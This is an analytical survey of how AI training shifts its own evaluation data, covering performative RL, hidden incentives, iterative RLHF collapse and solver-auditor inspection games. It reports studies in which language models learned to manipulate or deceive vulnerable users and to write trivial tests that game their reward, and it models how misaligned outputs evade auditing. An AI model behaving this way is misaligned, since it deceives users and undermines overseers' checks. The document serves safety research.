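In performative prediction, randomising removes the need for assumptions about the response. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that randomising over policies does the same in reinforcement learning if only the rewards respond to the policy. If the transitions respond too, a stable mixture of policies may not exist.

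The counterexample is a chain of stages with two actions. I will use ten stages. In environment A, the first action always leads to the next stage and the second does so 80% of the time. In environment B, these probabilities are reversed. A failure at any stage ends the run with no reward. The deployed policy always faces the environment in which it does worse.

An equal mixture of two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, one leaning slightly toward each, faces environment A half of the time and B the other half. Each policy passes a stage with probability about 0.9 and completes the chain about 35% of the time. Switching to the first action at a single stage gains as much in A as it loses in B. Switching at all ten stages raises the average completion rate to 55%, with 100% in A and 11% in B.

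The mixture is therefore *locally* stable but not *globally* stable. Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the current policies reach that stage. Global stability also counts the later stages that an alternative would reach more often. Mandal proves that no mixture in this example is globally stable. But a policy that actually always chose the first action would end up in environment B and complete the chain only 11% of the time. Choosing evenly is performatively optimal here, even though another policy scores better in a global comparison on the existing environments.

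An algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated value reaches local stability without any assumption about the response. For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a total distance q of some fixed reference. With discount factor g, a version of the algorithm then reaches a global gap of at most

gq/(1 − g)³

plus a term that vanishes over time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. At q = 0.1 the bound is 90, so it guarantees nothing, and it becomes informative only when q is below about 0.011.

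Mandal describes the remaining gap as unavoidable, but the lower bound that is also proportional to q applies only when data are scarce. With 20 actions and q = 0.1, it covers algorithms given at most 83 runs. The chain proves that some gap can remain even with unlimited data, but its bound is proportional to q².

We can apply this to evaluators by treating the selector's plan as the policy, the trained assistant's condition as the state, and the choice of evaluator as the action. If the state includes the assistant's weights, each evaluator's effect may follow fixed rules, and the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning. But if the selector tracks only error rates, its earlier choices will affect the weights in ways it can't see, so the transitions it sees will depend on its plan. A selector that checks one decision at a time might find nothing to improve and still miss a plan that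 works only by using the same evaluator many times in a row.

### Separating the choice from outside drift

None of the models with memory above, apart from Farina and Perdomo's, leaves room for changes that the learner doesn't cause. In contrast, Lee and Zrnic allow outside changes but no memory. They write the data in round t as

(1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ

where Pₜ is the outside source. In their credit-scoring simulation, the effect of a larger outside share depended on whether the source drifted. When Pₜ changed at random each round, retraining did better if α shrank quickly. When Pₜ stayed fixed, it did better if α remained large. A fixed outside source also makes the optimum easier to find, because with a convex loss its part of the performative risk is convex.

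A selector that observes only one run generally can't distinguish the effects of its own choices from outside drift. Suppose the test suite's error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15 after a switch from the judge to the tests. The policy may have adapted to the tests, or users may have started asking for programs that are harder to test. A second copy of the policy that stays with the judge and receives the same kinds of request would help. If the tests' error rate on that copy's programs has risen to 0.09, outside drift accounts for 0.04 of the rise and the switch accounts for the other 0.06.

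Lee and Zrnic use a similar comparison to search for the optimum. They deploy two slightly different models in the same round, each to half of the population. The term αPₜ is the same for both halves, so subtracting one distribution from the other cancels it and leaves (1 − α) times the difference between the two responses.

The comparison can't separate α from the strength of the response. A strong response in a tenth of the data can look the same as a weak response in all of it. This doesn't matter for predicting whether retraining will converge, because the convergence condition depends only on the product (1 − α)ε.

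Switching one policy back and forth is a poor substitute for keeping two copies. Ten rounds after the example assistant returns to the judge, 35% of the effect of the earlier switch remains in its outputs.

### When an early choice becomes hard to reverse

If ε is below 1, keeping the same evaluator for long enough erases the effects of earlier ones. An early choice can have permanent effects only if the same evaluator can lead to different final states.

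This can happen when the policy stops producing the outputs that another evaluator would reward. Suppose the assistant can write programs in two styles, one that A favours and one that B favours. It starts with even odds, and each training step with A doubles the odds in favour of A's style. After 10 steps, about one program in 1,000 is in B's style, and after 20 steps about one in a million. If each step samples 512 programs, as in the experiments with edited reward models, B's style appears about once every two steps after 10 steps of training, and about once every 2,000 steps after 20. B can reward its style only when the assistant writes a program in it, so undoing 20 steps of training could take a hundred times as long as doing them. A KL penalty would reduce the problem.

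Users can create a similar effect by leaving. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, model groups of users that grow when a system's predictions are more accurate for them than for other groups, and shrink when the predictions are less accurate. The developer retrains the system on data from the users who remain. With unlimited data and computing power, one group tends to take over, and which one can depend on the initial mix of users. Limited data or an imperfect training objective can let several groups persist.

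A model that is never retrained can become more accurate over time just because the people it predicts badly leave. Similarly, if users who dislike long answers leave, a judge that favours length will agree more often with the remaining users, even though the judge hasn't improved.

Restarting from an old checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy's weights, can show how much an early choice still matters. Suppose the selector used A for 20 rounds and then switched to B. The team can train a second copy with B from the checkpoint saved before A was used, then compare the two copies as both continue with B. If the assistant adapts by a tenth per round, and none of its programs were in A's style at the checkpoint, B's error rates on the two copies will differ by about 0.02 after 20 rounds with B and by less than 0.003 after 40.

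If the gap stops shrinking, the early choice has probably had a lasting effect. The restarted copy then shows what using B from the beginning would have achieved, which we can't learn from the original run. Restarting may also produce a good policy in fewer steps than trying to retrain the old one. In the example with two styles, restarting means repeating 20 steps instead of waiting about 2,000 for the first program in B's style.

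The comparison needs several runs of each kind, because training from the same checkpoint can produce different results by chance. It also needs the original versions of the evaluators and the same sequence of prompts. If the team uses a reward model that it has since retrained on the policy's outputs, some of A's influence will remain in the restarted run. Restoring the weights also won't bring back the users who left or undo what the remaining users learned about working with the old assistant.

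## Can a learner steer the data that will later judge it?

The selector and the policy could both come to benefit from the shifts they cause. The selector decides what the policy trains on, so it can favour evaluators that lead to outputs on which the selector scores well. The policy writes those outputs, which may become training data for the next reward model.

Three claims about such a learner are easy to confuse. The weakest is that its behaviour shifts the data. A stronger claim is that training rewards the shift, so behaviour that causes it becomes more common. The strongest is that the learner aims at the shift, meaning that it represents the shift and chooses actions to bring it about.

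Experimenters can show a shift by comparing runs that made different choices. To find out whether training rewards the shift, they can stop the benefit from reaching the learner and see whether the behaviour disappears. It is harder to establish that the system aims for the effect. One test would be to change which action produces it and see whether the system switches to the new action without more training. In Google's run with the misplaced penalty, hacks went unmentioned more often, and the penalty favoured leaving them out. That supports both a shift and a reward for it, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything.

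### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own input data. A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable.

In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way, regardless of any aims it may have.

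A recommender that learns from one click at a time has a hidden incentive to drive away unpredictable users. Losing them would raise its accuracy, but no single update connects a recommendation with the users who turn up next week. An outer loop can make that connection because it compares learners by results that their earlier behaviour has already influenced. In population-based training, several learners train side by side, and after each interval the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

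### How selection reveals an incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended predictions are zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes all variation from the other in the next round. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error, so over many rounds it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

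The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −½. The learner should maximize only the current round's reward, so it passes by defecting.

Learners trained without an outer loop nearly always passed both tests, apart from one algorithm discussed below. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed. A short calculation shows why. A learner that cooperates with probability p earns on average

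p − ½p − ½ = ½p − ½

where the first p comes from its own previous move. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Each learner's own updates push it towards defecting, but the outer loop copies the cooperator.

The learner in this game is a single number, which a formula converts into a probability of defecting. It doesn't represent future rounds, so it can't aim to affect them. Selection alone produced behaviour that looks like planning, which is a good reason not to infer that a learner aimed for a shift just because the shift was rewarded.

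Q-learning, which estimates the payoff of each action, can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though it was configured to ignore future rewards. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

### A fix that worked only in the small tests

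Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of a move then goes to whichever learner arrives next. If the two learners above swap places, the cooperator earns 0.1 − 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.85 and the defector earns 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.35, so the outer loop now copies the defector. In both tests, swapping brought undesired behaviour close to its level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and very short intervals, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

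The fix failed in a simulated news service where seeing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often when they liked what they saw. A small neural network chose the articles, and an outer loop of population-based training compared 20 copies of it every ten steps. Across 20 trials, the outer loop raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. The team had built drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased it. The increase occurred only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, while weaker recommenders caused less drift with the outer loop than without it.

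Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used the same simulation to explore a different approach. They mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then train the learner on the payoff it would have received if the delicate part had developed as it does under a default action. The learner therefore gains no reward by influencing that part.

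The learner can still influence the delicate part by accident, so the method also requires that such influence is unlikely to do harm. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure the payoff the method needs, so the designer has to calculate it from a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues also adopt a definition of intent under which an agent intentionally influences something if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. This definition is useful for design because it applies to any kind of agent, but they deliberately leave open what happens inside the system.

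### What a selector could learn

A selector of evaluators can be an outer loop of this kind. Suppose the coding assistant currently trains on the test suite, which has an error rate of 25%, and 70% of the assistant's programs are acceptable. A third evaluator, C, gives high scores only to very simple programs and has an error rate of 35% on the current outputs. After training on C, the assistant writes simple programs that clearly solve the easy requests and clearly fail the hard ones. C's error rate falls to 5%, but only 50% of the programs are acceptable.

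A selector that compares error rates on the current outputs would reject C, but one that trains a policy on each evaluator and compares the results would choose it. Searching for a performatively optimal choice therefore reveals an incentive that simple reselection hides. Whether this is a problem depends on what the selector measures. If it measures how many programs are acceptable, we want it to steer the outputs, and it would reject C.

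LASeR treats each internal payoff as the result of its latest pick, which mostly hides the effect of earlier picks. The same problem could still arise if a developer tuned LASeR's settings by the total payoff over many runs. This outer loop could favor settings that make the policy's answers easy to fit.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues can be applied to a selector by treating the policy's outputs as the delicate part and keeping evaluator θ as the default. The payoff for choosing θ′ then depends on its decoupled risk on the current outputs, DPR(θ, θ′). This removes the reward for making outputs easy to judge, but it also ignores any real improvement that θ′ would bring about. All of this extrapolates from experiments with toy games and simulated readers, none of which involved a selector choosing among evaluators.

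### When the policy writes its own tests

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice in averages across users. Training clearly rewarded influence over the source of feedback, but the models could have learned to target vulnerable users by responding to certain cues, without any broader aim.

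*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote tests that would later help judge its own work. The model first wrote test cases for a programming task and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, regardless of how thoroughly they covered the task. It then wrote a program and earned a further reward based partly on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests.

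Ordinary training reinforces the first step for rewards that arrive at the second. MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes this link. It trains each step only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer mustn't base this estimate on what actually happened next. Under this rule, weak tests earn nothing for making the program easier to write. Across ten runs, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

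Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, such a learner has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step, and multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes. Krueger's results suggest that selection could also favour weak tests again if a developer trains many models with MONA and keeps the one with the best final measured reward.

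A model trained with MONA won't learn good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

### How iterative RLHF can settle on bad outputs

In iterative RLHF, developers regularly retrain the reward model on new preferences about the policy's outputs. Retraining is meant to fix errors in the reward model that the policy has learned to exploit. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains how this can fail.

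They treat the process as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and φ\*(θ) denotes the parameters that fit the labels on the policy's outputs best. (Chakraborty and colleagues use the opposite order in *PARL*, where the reward leads and the policy follows.) Let J(θ, φ) be the average score that reward model φ gives to policy θ, minus a KL penalty. The policy's score after retraining is J(θ, φ\*(θ)), and its slope is

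∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *parameter-steering* term, measures how a change in the policy would alter its score by altering the next reward model. Standard iterative RLHF leaves this term out.

Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. They prove that it occurs in a simple case with a linear reward model, and a version with a single number shows how. The policy's output is a number y with true value

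10 exp(−0.3(y − 2)²)

so the best output is 2. The reward model can only give scores of the form wy, which can express "more is better" but not "stop at 2". Moving away from 0 costs the policy 0.1y², in place of a KL penalty, so for any given w it chooses y = 5w. After each choice, the reward model adjusts w slightly to bring its score closer to the true value.

When w starts at 0.2, y is 1. The score is 0.2 and the true value is 7.4, so w rises and the policy increases y. At y = 2, the score is 0.8 and the true value is 10, so w keeps rising and pushes the policy past the best output. The process settles at y = 3.96, where the score and the true value are both 3.14.

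At that point, the reward model scores the policy's output exactly right, and the policy can't raise its score under that model by changing the output. An accuracy check on current outputs would find nothing wrong, as with the stable but poor choices described earlier. The usual gradient is zero, but the steering term is −4.5 because a larger y would lower the true value and, after retraining, the score. A policy that took this into account would choose y = 1.94, which has a true value of 9.99.

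Foresight about retraining can make the policy better rather than more manipulative. If the reward model minimises squared error and can shift all its scores by a constant, full retraining makes its average score on the policy's outputs equal to their average label. A policy that maximises its score after retraining therefore maximises the average label, which is good if the labels are right and the policy can't influence them.

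### Making the policy account for retraining

The remedy, called *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large reward model, so one version approximates it for each output y by

−(r(y) − U(y)) × g(y)²

Here r is the score, U is the true value and g is the size of the score's slope with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction penalises outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. Since U is normally unknown, a second version, lookahead, estimates the error from how the latest retraining changed the scores. If retraining lowered an output's score, the reward model had probably overrated it.

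In a simulation with ten-dimensional outputs, standard training first moved towards the best output and then away from it, while the version of FPO that used true values came close to it. Enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256 also largely eliminated this collapse. Keeping all past training data let standard training approach the best output, but increasing the data store from 1 sample to 500 didn't reliably help.

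Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. An AI judge then compared the final models on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Against standard training, the version of FPO with access to the reference preferences won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121, while the lookahead version won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. Excluding ties, their win rates were 63.2% and 54.6%, respectively.

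The larger gain is weak evidence for the theory, because that version had more information. It used the reference preferences for all eight answers to choose among them, while standard training used those preferences only to retrain the reward model on the chosen answer. The reference was also a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, and it favored answers it could predict more easily. FPO may have done better partly because it kept the policy close to its starting point.

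The lookahead comparison is fairer, but it used one training run per method and the difference was small. Neither comparison shows collapse, which would mean that standard training made the language model worse over time.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has strictly positive curvature, so that a single best reward model exists. In the ten-dimensional simulation, the team checked 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at every one. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one based on the full formula.

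### Correcting the reward model instead

Ackermann and colleagues treat the mismatch between an old reward model and a new policy as a statistical problem. Their reweighting method, described earlier, changes how the reward model learns from old labels but doesn't train the policy to account for future retraining. It assumes that people's preference between any two answers stays the same, and that developers know how likely the starting policy was to write each answer. It needs no new labels, whereas iterative RLHF collects them in every round, with or without FPO.

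The theoretical guarantee depends heavily on the largest weight, W. With N labelled pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted reward model's loss on the new policy's outputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4WR + WC√(2 ln(2/δ)/N)

where C is the largest possible loss on one pair and R measures how flexible the reward model is. If W rises from 1 to 100, the second term stays the same size only with 10,000 times as many labels. Because the team flattened the weights in practice, this guarantee doesn't cover the method as they ran it. Nor does accurate reweighting guarantee that the policy will converge to the best one.

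The measured gains were still large in several settings. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the share of summaries that beat a reference rose from 80.5% with standard training to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, it rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts for another small model, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. These were single runs, and the method also changed the KL penalty, a change that accounted for much of the gain in the earlier comparison. The tasks and judges differ from those used to test FPO, so the win rates don't show which method is better.

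In the example with y, reweighting old labels to match the policy's output would change nothing at y = 3.96, because a reward model of the form wy already gives the right score there. But if the policy's outputs varied slightly and the reward model could add a constant to its scores, a model fitted to outputs near 3.96 would correctly give lower scores as y rises. The usual gradient would then move the policy back, and the policy could settle only at y = 1.94, the same as with foresight. A reward model that can correctly rank answers close to the policy's current ones may therefore make the steering term unnecessary. This fits the finding that a larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse.

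Foresight seems harmful in MONA but helpful in FPO because the policy can influence different things in each. Gauthier and colleagues assume a fixed source of labels, so a policy that anticipates retraining avoids outputs whose high scores won't last. In the programming experiment, the model wrote some of the later tests, so foresight led it to weaken them. If the labels came from users like those Williams and Carroll simulated, a policy with foresight could raise its future score by changing the users.

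### A policy trained to be easy to judge

Sometimes developers want the policy to shift the data in the evaluator's favour. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train policies for games and simulated robots whose performance is easy to predict from a short assessment, much as a driving test predicts how someone will drive elsewhere. They maximise the average over starting situations of

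V − β(V − V̂)²

where V is the policy's true expected return, V̂ is the evaluator's estimate and β sets how much accuracy matters. Training therefore deliberately rewards a shift towards behaviour that the evaluator can judge.

The squared term is what separates this from a policy that merely looks good. It penalises an overestimate as much as an equally large underestimate. With β = 0.1, consider three invented policies:

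| Policy | True return | Estimate | Evaluation-aware objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but underrated | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Accurately rated | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Overrated | 6 | 12 | 2.4 |

A learner trained on the estimate alone would choose the overrated policy. The evaluation-aware objective selects the accurately rated one, whose true return is one point below the best policy's.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, with a fixed evaluator, raising β can never increase the best policy's evaluation error or its return. Suppose one policy is best at a low β and another at a higher β. The second can overtake the first only if its error is no larger. The first was best at the low β despite having at least as much error, so its return must be at least as high. In experiments on three simple video games with a frozen evaluator, raising β reduced both error and return. Because the evaluator couldn't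 change, this is the clearest evidence that the policies themselves became easier to judge.

Training the evaluator alongside the policy recovered most of the lost return. On three simulated robot tasks, returns were between 99.9% and 105.2% of those from ordinary training. The average error of the estimated return was 4.18 on one task, compared with 5.28 for the best standard method, and 13.9 on another, compared with 35.3. On the third, the best standard method had a slightly lower error (15.8, compared with 16.5). The assessments added less than 1% to the data collected during training.

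Much of this improvement may come from a better evaluator. In a navigation task, the best standard method had an error of 2.11 on the ordinary policy and 1.97 on the evaluation-aware policy, while the new evaluator had an error of 1.65 on the evaluation-aware policy. Changing the policy therefore reduced the error less than changing the evaluator did, though Deshmukh and colleagues didn't report the new evaluator's error on the ordinary policy.

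In practice, training replaces V with the return from a single attempt. The squared term then also penalises variation between attempts, so the policy may become more predictable as well as easier to judge. A coding assistant, for example, could learn to avoid unusual solutions that sometimes work very well.

The method also needs true returns during training. In a game, these can be computed by counting points, but a coding assistant would need trusted labels on a sample of its own programs. If an AI judge supplied those labels and missed the same flaws as the evaluator, the squared term would reward agreement between them, even about bad programs. Training could then push the policy towards outputs that mislead both.

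## What balance do a policy and its auditor reach?

The evaluators described so far score every output the policy writes. When a thorough check takes a lot of effort, an evaluator may check only some outputs, and whether a check is worth the effort depends on how often the policy misbehaves. If the policy nearly always behaves well, most checks find nothing. But if the checks stop, training no longer discourages misbehaviour.

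Economists study this problem as the *inspection game*. In 1968, Gary Becker modelled an offender as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The inspection game adds an inspector, who weighs the cost of inspecting against the gain from catching an offence. If everyone obeys the law, the inspector does better to stop inspecting, but once inspections stop, people gain by breaking the law. In the only equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each with a particular probability.

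### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues' paper on incentives and correction comes closest to stating the problem of evaluator selection. It applies this game to two AI models in training. The *solver* is the policy, and the *auditor* is an evaluator that decides whether to send an output for a costly review. In the simplest version, the review always gives the right verdict. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

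The model has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if a review finds the output aligned, or if there is no review | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if a review finds the output misaligned | −1 |
| Ω | Solver's extra gain from a misaligned output | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a misaligned output | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's penalty for auditing an aligned output | 0.6 |
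| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

A misaligned output might be a persuasive but wrong answer. Ω represents whatever in ordinary training still favours such answers, for example raters who prefer confident answers.

Let a be the share of outputs that are aligned and q the share that the auditor audits. A misaligned output earns the solver an extra Ω but loses it r_A − r_M whenever there is an audit. An aligned output is therefore better for the solver by

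q(r_A − r_M) − Ω

An audit earns r_catch if the output is misaligned and costs r_fp if it is aligned, so its average payoff to the auditor is

(1 − a)r_catch − a·r_fp − r_audit = r_catch − r_audit − a(r_catch + r_fp)

In a mixed equilibrium, both expressions must be zero, because otherwise one of the models would do better by always making the same choice. This gives

a = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

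q = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

With the example values, half of the outputs are aligned and the auditor audits a quarter of all outputs. The next table shows what happens when the developer changes one reward at a time. Its last column gives the share of outputs that are misaligned and not audited, (1 − a)(1 − q).

| Change | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
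| Lower r_M from −1 to −3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.438 |
| Raise r_catch from 1 to 3 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.167 |

Doubling the difference between r_A and r_M halves the audit rate but leaves the alignment rate unchanged, so more misaligned outputs go uncaught. At first, the harsher penalty raises alignment, because with audits still at 25%, aligned outputs become better for the solver by half a point. But audits then catch fewer misaligned outputs and no longer benefit the auditor, so the audit rate falls until misaligned outputs are again as rewarding for the solver as aligned ones. A larger reward for catching misaligned outputs does shift the balance towards alignment, because auditing keeps benefiting the auditor until misaligned outputs are rarer.

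Each model's equilibrium rate therefore depends on the other model's rewards. Around 1990, the political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to the consequence for criminal justice, now called the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a known result and apply it to AI.

### When penalties do reduce misbehaviour

The paradox holds only if the equilibrium is mixed. If r_M were 0.6, the solver would lose only 0.4 by being caught, less than the 0.5 it gains from a misaligned output. It would then do best to produce misaligned outputs every time, even under constant auditing. A penalty just large enough to change this would raise alignment from zero to 50%, but a larger one would not raise it further. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) accepted much of Tsebelis's critique of policy analysis, but argued that a player's own payoffs affect its equilibrium behaviour in some cases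 but not others.

The paradox also requires the auditor to respond to the solver. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses *leadership*, in which the inspector announces an inspection rate and commits to it. Suppose the auditor in the example can commit to a rate and also loses one point for every misaligned output it fails to audit. The solver aligns every time if the rate is above 25% and misaligns every time if it is below. Just above the threshold, the audits catch nothing, and the auditor's average payoff is −0.25 × 0.8 = −0.20. Just below it, the auditor catches about a quarter of the misaligned outputs and misses the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 = −0.55. The auditor therefore commits to a rate slightly above 25%.

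Changing the rewards now has the opposite effects from before:

| r_catch | r_M | Auditor's best rate | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Just above 25% | 100% |
| 3 | −1 | Just below 25% | 0% |
| 3 | −3 | Just above 12.5% | 100% |

When each catch is worth three points, the auditor scores higher by letting the solver make some errors (−0.05) than by deterring them all (−0.20). The harsher penalty restores alignment by lowering the threshold for deterrence, so the auditor loses few points by deterring every error and has fewer catches to gain by staying below the threshold. A developer who rewards an auditor for each catch should therefore check whether the auditor can influence how many errors there are to catch.

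If the solver misaligns when the audit rate is exactly 25%, there is no best rate "just above" 25%, because the auditor can always lower any such rate slightly and still stay above 25%. Sanmay Das, Fang-Yi Yu and Yuang Zhang prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) that a costly audit game may have no best audit policy, only policies that get closer and closer to a limit they can't reach. In practice, a small safety margin solves this.

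Evidence from people supports only part of the theory. The theory predicts that higher punishments lead to fewer inspections rather than fewer crimes, which *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls a "strategic incentive effect". According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishment does reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mostly from the United Kingdom and concludes that the severity of punishment can affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for staying within the law.

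The standard equilibrium also leaves out how behaviour changes over time. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, analyses one far-sighted inspector facing many short-sighted, imperfectly rational offenders, and treats the choice of inspections as a problem of control over time. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the paradox with evolutionary game theory, where strategies spread through a limited population according to how well they do. Training an AI model is closer to these settings than to a single encounter between two perfectly rational players, because the model shifts gradually towards whatever behaviour has recently earned more reward.

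### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Suppose that in each round, alignment and auditing each change by a tenth of the corresponding incentive in the formulas above. If alignment starts slightly above 50%, the incentive to audit is negative and the audit rate falls. Misaligned outputs then become more rewarding, so alignment drops until the incentive to audit turns positive again. This cycle repeats about every 35 rounds. If both models update at the same time, the swings grow by about 75% per cycle until they reach the limits. If the models take turns, the swings stay the same size. As long as the rates stay within their limits, alignment still averages 50% and auditing 25% over a full cycle. As with the mixtures from no-regret learning, the average is a poor guide to the policy at any given moment.

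Agarwal and colleagues note that a broad family of learning methods can't be drawn to a mixed equilibrium of this kind. They also point out that a developer's preferred state, a fully aligned solver with no audits, is not an equilibrium, because without audits a misaligned output gains Ω however harsh the penalty is. They therefore propose to keep changing the rewards rather than fix them, relying on the models to adapt only gradually.

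Fixed rewards can put the equilibrium close to the ideal. With r_catch at 100 and r_M at −99, the formulas give 99% alignment and an audit rate of 0.5%. The argument for changing the rewards therefore has to be that training won't stay near such a point.

Changing rewards can fix this if the changes respond to behaviour in the right way. In the example, suppose the developer lowers r_M by 0.02 for each percentage point that alignment is below 50%, and raises it by the same amount for each point above. Small swings then shrink by about a quarter per cycle, even when both models update at once. The equilibrium is unchanged, but training now returns to it after a disturbance. If the developer later held r_M at −1, the models might stay where they were for a while, until a small disturbance started to grow again.

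### A bandit that chooses the rewards

The controller that Agarwal and colleagues built is a bandit algorithm, not a rule of this kind. It chooses among eight sets of rewards, called *reward profiles*.

The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor then sees the problem and the program, and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. Under the default profile, the solver earns 1 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor catches. It earns 0.1 for abstaining or for a wrong program that the auditor misses. The other seven profiles change some of these rewards, for example by increasing the reward for abstaining or by penalising the auditor more for missed bugs.

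The controller's yardstick is a separate table of values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed by the auditor | −1.0 |

An output cut off at the length limit scores zero. Like BayesianRouter, the controller uses Thompson sampling, drawing a random score for each profile around the average of its past results. It also discounts old results by a tenth per round, because a profile's value depends on earlier training.

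### What happened in the coding experiment

Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. They trained on 3,609 problems from three standard collections for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the solver followed by 75 to the auditor. The team measured the solver's hallucination rate on 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each. This rate is the share of all attempts that produced a wrong program instead of a correct one or an abstention.

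With the adaptive rewards, this rate fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.598 with the default profile fixed throughout, at 0.608 with a fixed binary reward (0 or 1), and at 0.622 when the solver was trained without an auditor. The final rate with adaptive rewards was 52% lower than the best of these three baselines.

The gain partly carried over to 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The solver's hallucination rate there was 0.5675, compared with 0.8400 for the model trained with the fixed binary reward. The programs it submitted were also correct more often than those of any other system compared. But it abstained far more often, so its overall value was lower than that of the untrained model, the binary-reward model and the solver trained alone.

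These abstentions were mostly well chosen. When the team forced the solver to answer, 99% of its programs failed on the LiveCodeBench problems where it would have abstained, compared with 85% on all LiveCodeBench problems. On the held-out problems, the figures were 86% and 58%. So the low value on LiveCodeBench doesn't mean the solver was giving up on problems it could solve.

The result comes from the value table, which gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for abstaining. If 99% of the forced programs are wrong, submitting them is worth more than abstaining once the auditor catches about 73% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues write that abstaining is preferable to an incorrect attempt, but in their table this is true only when the auditor misses the error. They interpret the result as poor calibration on a new kind of problem and suggest adjusting the table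 or continuing to train on the new problems.

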